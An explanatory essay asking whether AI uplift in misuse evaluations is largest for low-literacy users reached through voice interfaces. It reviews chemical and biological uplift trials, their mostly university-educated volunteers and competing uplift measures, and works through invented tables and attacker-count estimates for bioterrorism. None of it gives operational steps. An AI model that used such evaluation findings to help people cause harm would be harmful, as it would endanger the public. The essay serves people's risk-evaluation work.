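# Whether AI uplift is largest for low-literacy users reached through voice interfaces

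## What the question asks

In AI evaluation, uplift is how much access to an AI system improves a person's performance at a task. Researchers usually measure it with a randomised trial, in which they give one group of volunteers the AI system and a second group something else, set both groups the same task and compare the results. Some of these trials cover ordinary work such as programming or customer service. In others, researchers study misuse to find out how much closer an AI system would bring someone to doing serious harm.

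Results from uplift trials inform decisions about whether and how to release a model. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who have run such trials. Their paper, *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, describes one difficulty as the inability to recruit real attackers. Researchers instead use students, professionals and specialists in the field, nearly all of whom read well and have spent many years in school. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) lists heavy reliance on Western, educated volunteers among the things that keep results from generalizing to other people.

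Hundreds of millions of adults cannot read, and AI systems that answer spoken questions could now reach some of them. Suppose a company measures the uplift from a new model among graduates, finds it small and releases the model with a voice interface. If people who cannot read gain more than the graduates did, the company has underestimated the effect on a large group it never tested. If they gain less, testing only graduates was the more cautious choice and did not make the decision worse. The answer depends on evidence, but also on what "uplift", "voice" and, above all, "largest" mean.

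### People and comparisons

"Uplift" has no settled meaning. Kelly and colleagues found that the research institute RAND used it for any gain in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute tied it to help for people who intend harm, and OpenAI applied it to changes between versions of a model. RAND's broad sense is the useful one for this question because it lets evidence from ordinary work inform the study of misuse. Although the word implies a gain, measured uplift can be zero or negative, and Paskov and colleagues point out that some trials have found no improvement.

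The control condition is what the comparison group may use instead of the AI. This is usually internet search, though some researchers offer human experts or other software. One researcher in the interviews said that the effect is "always relative to something", and the choice of comparison matters a great deal for people who cannot read. A page of search results gives them almost no help, so almost any spoken advice will look like a large uplift. If they can instead phone a knowledgeable cousin, as they might at home, the uplift shrinks even though the AI is just as good.

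In uplift studies, a novice is someone without training in the task's field, whatever their general education. A historian with a doctorate is a novice in a biology laboratory. A non-reader is an adult who cannot read a simple sentence in any language they speak. A low-literacy user is an adult who reads with difficulty or not at all. This includes non-readers as well as people who can work through a text message but not the leaflet in a box of medicine. Voice is a convenience for slow readers who may still get something out of a typed chatbot, but a non-reader with nobody to help can use a chatbot only by voice.

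"AI literacy", a common phrase in this research, means skill in using AI systems rather than the ability to read. One interviewee at an AI company, quoted by Paskov and colleagues, expected little uplift for a complete novice who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it. Many non-readers would start without either kind of literacy, and it would be hard to tell from an afternoon's trial which lack was holding them back.

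### What counts as a voice interface

The oldest kind of voice interface is interactive voice response (IVR), an automated phone line that plays recordings and takes key presses or simple spoken commands. It works on the cheapest telephone, but the caller hears only what someone recorded in advance. Speech recognition turns spoken words into text, and synthetic speech turns text into sound, but neither produces an answer by itself. For example, a phone can use synthetic speech to read a web page aloud, but the listener still has to find the right page.

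A voice agent holds a spoken conversation, with a language model producing the replies. The difference from an IVR line that matters most for uplift is that the user can ask something nobody anticipated, say that the answer made no sense, and ask again. Good results from a recorded advice line are therefore evidence that non-readers can act on what they hear, but they don't show how well the same people would manage a conversation in which they have to frame the questions themselves.

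Engineers build voice agents in two ways. In the first, speech recognition transcribes the question, a language model answers in text, and synthetic speech reads the answer out. A mistake in the transcript carries through to the answer. In the second, the language model takes in the sound directly. *Greater accessibility can amplify discrimination in generative AI* (Holtermann, Bui and colleagues, 2026) lists the advantages of the second design as less delay, no transcription errors, and the ability to pick up tone and emphasis.

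They also found a drawback to voice input, which is that it can increase gender stereotyping. They played eight such models matched recordings of women and men speaking the same words, and asked which of two terms, such as "lawyer" and "legal assistant", better described the speaker. Several models leaned towards the stereotype, and in most of the comparisons with written input they leaned further when given a recording than when given the same words in writing under a man's or woman's name. The recordings covered only British and American English, and the test involved describing speakers rather than advising them. Still, the experiment is a reason not to assume that uplift measured with typed questions will be the same with spoken ones. The same team's survey on voice access shares a common limitation in this subject, because it was a written online questionnaire for 1,000 American adults,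 which people who cannot read could hardly have filled in.

### How many adults cannot read

Holtermann and colleagues put the number of adults with limited literacy at 739 million, 77% of them in sub-Saharan Africa and Central or Southern Asia. The figure is for 2024 and comes from the UNESCO Institute for Statistics database. The UN Development Programme still used it in September 2026, to open its article *The words that change lives* (2026).

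About two-thirds of these adults are women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). The same page places only six in ten of these adults in "just two regions", which conflicts with the 77% figure. A slip seems likely, because six in ten matches the share living in ten countries. *International Literacy Day* (2025), Light of Truth's summary of UNESCO's fact sheet for that year, puts 441 million of the 739 million in those countries.

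In 2024, 88% of adults worldwide could read and write, compared with 69% in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). In both sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia, 84 women are literate for every 100 men. More than 40% of women aged 25 to 64 in sub-Saharan Africa cannot read, according to the website Education Progress. Its analysts also followed age groups over time and concluded that world literacy has risen mostly because children who went to school grew up, and much less because adults who had missed school learned later. Most non-readers therefore had no schooling or poor schooling, so any comparison between them and readers is also a comparison between people with different amounts of schooling.

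The 739 million includes anyone who can read but not write, so it is not quite a count of non-readers as defined above. The UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *SDG indicator metadata* (2025) defines literacy as being able to read and write, with understanding, a short and simple sentence about one's everyday life. ESCWA's *Adult literacy rate*, a glossary entry from the UN's commission for Western Asia, classifies anyone who cannot do both as illiterate.

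Other errors pull the total down. In most countries the figures come from a census or household survey that asks people whether they can read and write, and often one member of the household answers for everyone. Our World in Data's *How is literacy measured?* gives the example of people who "write" their name by drawing a familiar shape. Some governments instead infer literacy from schooling (six years of primary school in Greece, two in Paraguay), although in many low-income countries a large share of second-grade pupils cannot read a single word of a short text. The regional figures come from a statistical model. Nobody has worked out whether the combined errors make the total too high or too low, so it is useful for showing the rough scale of illiteracy and where it is concentrated, but not for much more.

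The data are worse for low-literacy users. The official rate is a yes-or-no measure, but according to the United Nations' *Youth/adult literacy rate*, an earlier note on the same indicator, real skill lies on a continuum that the rate does not capture. A person who counts as literate may be unable to fill in a job application or follow written health instructions, the examples in Our World in Data's *Literacy rates* (2026). Japan and Italy have almost identical, nearly perfect literacy rates, yet their adults score quite differently on proper reading tests. Low-literacy users must outnumber non-readers, probably by a wide margin, and some of them live in rich countries.

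### What "largest" could mean

Comparing the uplift of two groups requires each group's success rate with and without the AI. In a hypothetical example, a population has 90 readers and 10 non-readers. Researchers give both groups the same task, and officials have decided that a group becomes dangerous once 30% of its members can succeed.

| Invented example | Readers | Non-readers |
|---|---|---|
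| Success without AI | 20% | 2% |
| Success with AI | 35% | 10% |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 5 |
| Difference in points | 15 | 8 |
| Threshold crossed (30%) | Yes | No |
| Total contribution (extra successes) | 13.5 | 0.8 |

Uplift here is largest among non-readers by ratio but not by the other three measures, so two people who agree on all the facts could still disagree about whether non-readers gain most.

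The ratio divides the success rate with AI by the rate without it. It reflects a real change, since a group that could hardly do the task at all now sometimes manages it. But the ratio is unstable when the starting rate is close to zero. If the trial had 50 non-readers in its control group, a 2% success rate means one person succeeded. If a second person had succeeded by luck, the ratio would have fallen from 5 to 2.5, and if nobody had succeeded, it would be undefined. The comparison also depends on measuring successes rather than failures. AI reduces failures by about 19% among readers (from 80 in a hundred to 65) and only 8% among non-readers (from 98 to 90).

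The difference in points is one rate minus the other, and it is steadier. The same lucky non-reader would have changed it from 8 points to 6. It gives how many more people out of every hundred can now do the task, which is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that AI "helps" one group more than another.

Whether a group crosses a threshold depends on its final level as well as its gain, and on where officials set the threshold. Only the readers cross a 30% threshold, but only the non-readers cross a 5% threshold, because the readers were already above 5% without AI. Evaluators deciding whether a model is safe to release will often care most about this measure, and they should set the threshold before seeing the results.

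A group's total contribution is its gain in points multiplied by its size. In the example, non-readers account for about 6% of the extra successes. With these gains, they would have to make up roughly 65% of the population to match the readers' contribution. About 12% of the world's adults cannot read and write, but the share is far higher in some districts, so a local answer could differ from a global one. The calculation also assumes that everyone attempts the task. That may be reasonable for a farmer with a sick crop, but it is plainly wrong for misuse, where the total must count only people who would try.

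Researchers often compare trials with different scoring by expressing gains in standard deviations. They divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. Kelly and colleagues want every trial to report the effect in its original units as well, and the invented example shows why. When each group's gain is divided by the spread of its own scores without AI, the readers gain 0.38 standard deviations and the non-readers gain 0.57. The order has reversed again, this time because nearly every non-reader fails without AI, so their scores hardly vary. In a group that started near zero, a gain that looks large in these units may amount to a few people in a hundred.

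## Who has taken part in misuse uplift studies

Most participants in misuse uplift studies are university students. The rest are mainly graduates, scientists and employees of laboratories or AI companies. No known study has enrolled people who cannot read, and none has measured how people perform when they use the AI only by voice.

These studies therefore do sample educated people, as suspected. How much that matters depends on the task, because schooling helps with laboratory work and computer work in different ways. The results also depend on which models were tested. The largest laboratory trial used models from mid-2025, so its findings are weak evidence about a model released in late 2026.

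### The early studies

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier studies. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The first was a classroom exercise in 2023, in which a few groups of non-scientists questioned chatbots. The exercise had no control group, so it could show that chatbots gave relevant information but not that they gave more than a search engine would.

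In 2024, RAND had 15 small teams plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The viability of their plans did not differ significantly between the two conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students the same year. Any uplift was mild, and it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Anthropic tested Claude 3 with 30 experts and also found no significant effect. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes the early controlled studies as limited evidence that general-purpose models added much to what people could already do with the internet.

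Anthropic's 2025 trials, by contrast, found a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4 and a 1.70-fold uplift from Claude Sonnet 4, with only eight to ten people in each group. Zhang, Knight and colleagues note in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that these results contributed to the company's decision to release Opus 4 under stricter safety measures. Because so few participants can influence a release, it is more important to know who they are.

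### Work at the laboratory bench

Laboratory work takes physical skill as well as knowledge, and it is much harder to test than planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such test, which the research group Active Site ran near Boston from June to August 2025. The 153 volunteers had little or no laboratory experience. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five basic tasks. Three of these formed the core sequence, which used harmless substitutes to represent the main stages of producing a virus.

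Participants received no instruction in the laboratory work, but they all had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers split them into two groups. Each person got a set of objectives, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included things they did not need. Both groups could search the web, watch videos and read discussion forums. One group could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The researchers blocked email and messaging so that help from other people would not affect the comparison, but this also removed the kind of help a non-reader would probably depend on most.

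Undergraduates made up 81% of the sample, and more than four in five participants came from STEM fields. Of the 146 participants whose education was recorded, all had at least a high-school diploma or its equivalent, and 22 had gone no further.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) finished the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

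The group with AI did slightly better on other measures. In keeping cells alive, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with AI was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. In exploratory tests, no type of participant clearly gained more than the others.

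Including non-readers in proportion to their numbers would not have helped much. They make up 12% of the world's adults, so the sample would have included 18 of them, nine in each group. Even if they had done as well as the students, on average fewer than one non-reader in each group would have finished.

One of the co-authors, writing for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, says the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions. He warns that it is unclear whether such trials overestimate or underestimate what would happen outside them. Many participants may have been slow to learn how to use the models well, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image to a model. Companies also released four new leading models while the trial was running, so it was soon out of date.

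Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn physical skills more easily from a demonstration than from text. A non-reader could also follow a narrated video in a language they knew. A voice agent on an ordinary phone call can describe a movement but not show it, which is a reason to expect a voice-only service to help less with hands-on work than the same model on a smartphone with a camera and a screen.

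The only known experience with speech in misuse uplift studies comes from a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited ten laboratory employees who had never done the kind of bench work being tested. All ten could use the internet, and five of them could also use ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from late 2024. Everyone attempted a common three-day laboratory procedure, and an expert helped anyone who got stuck.

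Three of the five participants with AI finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four with AI had finished. The paper reports that one more person in the control group succeeded on the second attempt, but it gives that group's total as three instead of two. Whichever total is correct, the result is compatible with a large uplift or with none because each group had only five people. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a test of the method.

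While designing the pilot, the researchers had volunteers use a version of ChatGPT that handled video, sound and text. They expected untrained people to respond better to spoken and visual instructions than to written ones, but the volunteers generally found the interface distracting and used text instead. The model also gave poor directions for using the equipment, and often referred to a red button that the machine did not have. For the trial itself, the researchers switched to typed questions and written answers, and report that o1 seemed to resolve these problems.

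The remark covers an unstated number of volunteers, and it is hard to tell whether they disliked the sound, the video or the bad advice. They could also all read, and someone who reads easily will drop a clumsy voice interface as soon as text is available, while a non-reader would have to persist with it or give up. Still, the remark is evidence against assuming that speech suits people simply because they are untrained. Participants in the main trial complained that o1's written answers were too detailed and slowed them down, but they could at least skim them, which is much harder with a spoken answer.

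### Questions and plans on a screen

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, found a much larger effect on work done entirely at a computer. Their participants answered difficult biology questions or solved programming problems related to biology, and had up to 13 hours for the longest task. The control group could search the internet but not use AI, including the AI summaries above search results. The other group could choose from models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

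Forty-seven participants had STEM backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single programming task, either with or without AI. The other ten, whom Zhang and colleagues call the non-STEM cohort, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it.

All ten had at least some college education. Seven held a bachelor's or master's degree, in subjects such as English literature, film and psychology, and an eighth was studying for a master's. One of the remaining two was taking a degree in computer science, despite the cohort's name. Most people who did the written tasks were staff paid by the hour, and some participants in the study had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts for them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people from "diverse non-expert backgrounds" can match experts with the help of AI, but the participants'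 backgrounds varied in subject and not in amount of schooling.

AI multiplied novices' odds of answering correctly by 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The odds are the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones, so accuracy of 5% means odds of 5 to 95. The headline result is worded as novices with AI being 4.16 times as accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats that wording, but accuracy rose by less than that. It went from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is still a large effect, at roughly three and a half times as high or a gain of 12 percentage points. On three of the four question sets for which the researchers had scores from experts without AI, novices with AI beat the experts.

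People with less education might have gained as much. On most of the question sets, the models alone did better than the novices who used them, and participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. If the best strategy is to pass the question to the model and accept its answer, the user's education matters less. Someone who can't read could do that by voice if somebody read out the question.

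Other details suggest that the participants' reading contributed to their results. Of those with AI, 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared the answers of different models. AI also gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. The control group averaged 58% and the group with AI 53%. Zhang and colleagues think that the paper removed the need to search the literature, which is where AI would have helped. This is weak evidence, because only 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left out part of its instructions. If their explanation is right, though, the paper was a good substitute for AI only because the control group could read it, and it would not have helped people who can't read.

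Amazon's study, which Gupta and colleagues published in July 2026, is the largest. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and ended up with 527 usable entries. Each participant read a one-page profile of an imaginary attacker and wrote a plan in one of the four CBRN domains from the attacker's point of view. The model was unnamed and not yet released.

Some participants planned with internet search and others with the model. A third group planned with search on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. Gupta and colleagues called an uplift "material" only if the difference in scores was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale. The difference also had to appear both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used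 it to revise an existing one.

Only the radiological domain met that standard. The developer changed the model's training and content filters, and in a repeat test the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The other domains did not meet the standard, even though the model's instruction was often good. Experts rated the instruction as equal to or better than an expert's in 19% to 69% of the plans made with AI, depending on the domain. However, people with some college science can already find much of this by searching, which narrows the gap between the groups. Among non-readers the gap might be wider, or it might disappear because they could not use the model's instruction either. The Amazon results don't show which.

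In three domains, the study required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in a relevant science, because Gupta and colleagues judged that people without technical education could not act on a model's guidance. Advanced Placement courses taken at school counted, so the requirement was low by the standards of American universities. The nuclear domain had no minimum, which made its entry rule the most open in any of these studies, but its participants were recruited in the same drive and had to produce the same kind of written plan.

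| Study | Participants | Control condition | Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, 81% undergraduates | Internet without AI | Basic laboratory work over eight weeks | Leading models of mid-2025 | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 employees of a national laboratory | Internet | Three-day laboratory procedure | ChatGPT o1 | 3 of 5 finished at first attempt with AI, 1 of 5 without |
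| Zhang and colleagues | 47 people with STEM backgrounds; 10 others, all with some college | Internet without AI | Biology questions and programming | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and others | Accuracy about 17% with AI, 5% without |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 usable entries; college-level course required in three of four domains | Internet search | Written plans | Unnamed pre-release model (published July 2026) | Material uplift in one of four domains |

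### Why the volunteers are so educated

Some studies formally required participants to be able to read, and others could not be completed without reading. Hong and colleagues required enough English to follow written technical and safety instructions. Zhang and colleagues had participants read each question in a document and keep written notes. Amazon's team recruited through professors, student and faculty mailing lists and social media, and had everyone who registered fill in a survey about their degree and courses. Someone who could not read might never have received the invitation, and would have dropped out at the survey.

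In the summer of 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers about 16 studies, seven of which dealt in some way with misuse by an attacker. The median study had 110 participants. Most of the studies used convenience sampling, recruiting the people who were easiest to reach through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

Cost is one reason researchers recruit at universities. An interviewee who studied legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and, according to METR, needed the full attention of four people for more than a year. A team with those constraints will look for volunteers at nearby universities, where many people are free in the summer and can attend 39 sessions.

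Researchers could not recruit real attackers even with more money, so they have to use stand-ins, or proxies. Paskov and colleagues point out that proxies differ from attackers in their motives, incentives and constraints, so the estimate depends on how well the study design makes up for these differences. Amazon's one-page profile, for example, gave participants a motive and a budget to imagine, and a student can play that part reasonably well. But a student cannot set aside 15 years of schooling, so role-play cannot replace recruiting people without that schooling.

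The choice of people to stand in for attackers can change a study's result. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a paper on open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), says that uplift results are sensitive to the people involved and the resources they receive, which makes the choice of attacker profile especially important. A company cannot recall an open-weight model after release, so it has little chance to correct a wrong guess about who would use it.

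McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for how developers report tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The first version mainly covers tests of the model alone, but an appendix offers preliminary guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It recommends that samples represent the most relevant users, since uplift could depend on many user characteristics that researchers do not yet fully understand. It also warns that employees of AI companies may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers. The same concern applies to Los Alamos employees and to the paid staff in Zhang and colleagues' study.

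Most of McCaslin and colleagues' interviewees thought that participants should receive AI training, or already know the tools, when the aim is to find the most a model can do. Following this advice would make samples even less representative of people who cannot read. The advice is sensible for estimating an upper limit among capable users, but a trial that follows it can still reveal little about someone who has never used a chatbot.

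The public record also has gaps. Three of the 16 studies covered in Paskov and colleagues' interviews were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often leave unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task, or even whether it was a multiple-choice exam. Developers may have tested newer models or different kinds of people without publishing the results.

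McCaslin and colleagues want researchers to report how they recruited participants, and details such as age, education and previous experience in the field. They also ask anyone using a convenience sample to consider how it may have affected the results. They do not list reading ability. Years of education are a fair substitute for it among American undergraduates, but a poor one among adults who spent several years in school and still cannot read.

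## Three views of who gains most

No known trial has compared non-readers with readers, so views on which group gains more rest on reasoning about what AI supplies and what its users must bring themselves. One view is that non-readers gain most because they start with so little access to written knowledge. Another is that AI advice does little for people below a certain level of skill. Some people who work on misuse argue that the dangerous gains come first to users who already have some training.

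The skill floor and the expert-first argument are published positions, although neither was written with illiteracy in mind. The claim that non-readers gain most has been published for beneficial uses, but no known publication extends it to misuse, so that part of the case is a reconstruction.

### Non-readers gain most

Written search and typed chatbots are close to useless to someone who cannot read. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, calls text interfaces "a non-starter" for communities such as those in parts of Mozambique, where 81% of women are not literate and only 20% understand Portuguese. About two-thirds of the world's roughly 7,000 spoken languages have no written form, so many people could learn to read only in a second language. *Breaking the Barriers of Text-Hungry and Audio-Deficient AI* (2025) proposes systems that convert speech to speech without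 text. Its examples of possible jobs include a technician who diagnoses electrical faults by talking to an AI system in Bambara, a language of Mali.

Non-readers also often need the most help. *FormBharo* (2026), which describes a voice agent that fills in an enrolment form for callers in rural India, notes that more than half of women in the poorest fifth of the population cannot read at all. Without AI, a graduate can still use a search engine, but a woman who cannot read has to rely on what the people around her know, so AI should make a bigger difference to her.

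Some definitions of uplift almost guarantee that it will be largest for low-literacy users. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing performance with AI by performance without it as the main measure. If nobody in a group can do the task unaided, the ratio is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. This would often happen with non-readers on tasks that depend on written knowledge. But the ratio would be infinite whether AI enabled 1% or 90% of them to succeed, so it is a poor measure of how much they gained.

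Privacy is another part of the case. A non-reader can ask a relative to read something aloud, but some questions are hard to ask a relative. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) presents a chatbot for menstrual health in Pakistan, and researchers have built others for reproductive health in places where people find the subject shameful. The same reasoning applies to misuse, because a question about how to cause harm might alarm whoever heard it. Voice weakens the argument, though, because other people in the room can overhear a spoken question. A family may also share one phone.

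The argument about systems that do the work themselves is the part of the case most likely to grow stronger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* defines uplift partly as a reduced need for human expertise. One of its examples is a system that plans projects and uses other software, and that helped junior researchers carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Junior researchers have had far more schooling than most people who cannot read, but each step a system takes over no longer depends on the user's education. If a system could complete the whole task, the user would only have to state the goal, which does not require reading. This applies best to work done on a computer, because a person still has to do physical tasks such as repairing a pump or treating a goat.

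One reply is that non-readers can already get a lot of information without AI. *Speaking volumes*, Viamo's account of its own phone service, reports that the service reaches millions of people a month on simple phones, with information on 30 to 40 topics. Before Viamo added generative AI, callers chose from menus of recordings. Non-readers can also listen to the radio, watch narrated videos and ask their neighbours. Comparing AI only with a search engine would therefore overstate their uplift. The overstatement would be large for questions about planting dates or vaccinations, which somebody has probably already answered in a recording, and smaller for unusual questions.

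Voice interfaces may also remove less of the barrier than the argument assumes. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Why AI Still Doesn’t Understand How We Speak* (2026) describes a research project in Ghana on speech recognition, which remains unreliable or unusable for millions of people because its designers did not account for the variety of ways people talk. People who cannot read are unable to switch to typing when the system misunderstands them.

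Holtermann and colleagues agree that voice opens AI to groups that text shuts out, but they warn that these groups may be less inclined to question what it tells them. This could raise or lower their uplift, because trusting users gain more than sceptical ones when the advice is right and lose more when it is wrong.

### Gains need a skill floor

Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding people with no technical training from most of Amazon's study. One is that such people cannot turn a model's instructions into action, so an evaluation should concentrate on those who "can plausibly act on the model's guidance". The other is that they face barriers at every stage, from understanding technical terms to doing the practical work, which make success implausible even with a very capable model.

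These two reasons support different conclusions. People who cannot act on guidance will get almost no uplift, but people who face barriers at every stage might still get a good deal of help with some of them. AI could even multiply their chance of success several times and still leave it too small to matter. Amazon wanted to know who might become dangerous, and either reason was enough for that purpose. But only the claim that untrained people cannot act on guidance contradicts the view that non-readers gain most.

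The floor also varies with the task. Gupta and colleagues set no minimum in the nuclear domain because introductory courses teach little relevant to the risk they were studying, so people with a little training are in much the same position as people with none. Where they did set a floor, it was technical education, and most of the world's readers would fall below it too because they have never taken a college science course. A mechanic who cannot read, however, may know a great deal about engines and be well placed to use spoken advice about one. The argument for a skill floor does not by itself show that reading is the skill that matters.

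The AI company employee whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested another floor, expecting little uplift in anyone who had not yet learned to use generative AI. If six months of learning is enough, as this person thought it might be, many people could get above that floor. Non-readers might need longer, because they cannot use written guides or look back over earlier answers, or less time, because asking a question aloud is already familiar. This is one person's expectation rather than a study result. Another interviewee wanted studies to separate how well people use AI now from how well they would use it after several years of practice, which is often what a company releasing a model needs to know.

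The idea of a skill floor, a minimum level of skill that people need to benefit from AI, has its best support in physical work. Romero-Severson and colleagues emphasise the large gap between describing a project with AI's help and carrying it out in a laboratory, especially for people without relevant expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* likewise predicts that people acting alone will gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and will still be limited by their lack of expertise and practical skill. The review also cites an analysis that disagrees, arguing that researchers have overstated the barrier of tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice and find hard to put into words.

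A study that excludes a group cannot show that the group gains nothing, which weakens the evidence for a floor. Amazon's team decided whom to exclude before it had any results. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees made a similar point about tasks, arguing that researchers who find no uplift on one route to harm cannot rule it out on routes they did not test. This leaves the question open, but anyone who expects large gains among non-readers still has to explain how they would get through the practical steps.

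### Trained people gain first

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It also predicts that specialists in other fields will use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists in the field itself will gain speed and breadth more than new basic competence. There is a little evidence for this view, known as complementarity. In OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4, accuracy rose by 0.88 points out of ten among experts and 0.25 among students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

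A critic of Active Site's laboratory trial went further in 2026, arguing that when a model improves, experts will benefit before novices do because they already know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. On this view, uplift among experts gives earlier warning than uplift among novices. A company that waited for untrained people to succeed at a dangerous task might by then have been helping trained people with it for years. The critic added that some past attackers had advanced scientific training, and that the people to worry about most are those held back by a few specific gaps, which AI is well suited to filling.

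METR also published a call for researchers to start piloting studies of expert uplift, since Active Site's trial directly tested only whether novices could do laboratory work. Such studies would be harder to run because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at original research is harder to define than success at an established procedure.

One reply to the critic was that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would kill on a large scale if given the chance. The United States has about 300 million people and 200,000 biology PhDs, so there would be 300 such novices and 0.2 such experts. Novices would then account for more successful attacks unless each expert was over 1,500 times as likely to succeed. The critic answered that timing still matters and that an expert's attempt would do more damage. Both points are compatible with the arithmetic,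 because the group that becomes dangerous first may not be the one that later accounts for most attacks.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) gives rough figures for these groups in a scenario where future AI teaches laboratory skills and helps with planning. The figures are for people with enough money to make an attempt.

| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in points | Extra people able to do it |
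|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs with laboratory training | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 2 | 20 | 30,000 |
| STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 11 | 10 | 2 million |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 million |

Experts gain most in percentage points, while STEM graduates gain most by ratio and contribute the most extra people. Righetti also assumes that PhDs are the most likely to attempt an attack, and that AI would double the small share of graduates and others who attempt one. Multiplying these figures gives about 0.13 additional capable attackers a year among STEM graduates, 0.04 among others and 0.01 among PhDs. This supports the view that the partly trained gain more than experts or novices. However, the percentages are judgments, and the ten-point gain among graduates is part of Righetti's definition of the scenario. The table includes hardly any non-readers,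 because the model counts only people who could afford equipment costing at least $10,000.

Gupta and colleagues left experts out of Amazon's study. They argue that including people who are already capable would inflate the measured effect. This is unconvincing for a study with a control group, because the comparison subtracts what experts can do without AI. They also point out that most companies use their safety frameworks to assess whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. That is a legitimate question, but a study designed to answer it will not provide the early warning that proponents of the expert-first argument call for.

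### A chain of steps

People who expect non-readers to gain most and people who believe in a skill floor can both be right about the same task. Suppose the task has five steps and a person must succeed at all of them. One step is finding and understanding the information, and the other four are practical. If success at one step does not change the chance of success at another, the chance of finishing is the five chances multiplied together.

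In this invented example, AI raises a non-reader's chance of completing the information step from 0.1 to 0.9, while the chance for each of the other four steps stays at 0.5. For a reader, the chance for the information step rises from 0.6 to 0.95, and the others stay at 0.7.

- Non-readers: 0.1 × 0.5⁴ = 0.6% without AI, and 0.9 × 0.5⁴ = 5.6% with it.
- Readers: 0.6 × 0.7⁴ = 14.4% without AI, and 0.95 × 0.7⁴ = 22.8% with it.

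AI makes non-readers nine times as likely to finish and readers 1.6 times as likely. Readers still gain more in percentage points, 8.4 compared with 5.0 for non-readers. AI has almost removed the barrier to information, as people who expect non-readers to gain most would predict. But most non-readers then fail at one of the practical steps, as people who believe in a skill floor would predict.

Medical researchers face the same choice between ratios and differences when they ask which patients benefit most from a treatment. In *Absolute vs. relative effects*, Andersen (2021) looked at 28 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with a yes-or-no main outcome and found that 17 compared subgroups by ratio, nine by difference and only one by both. Andersen recommends reporting both, or at least justifying the choice.

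A large uplift ratio on one task may also lead to a much smaller change in overall risk. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

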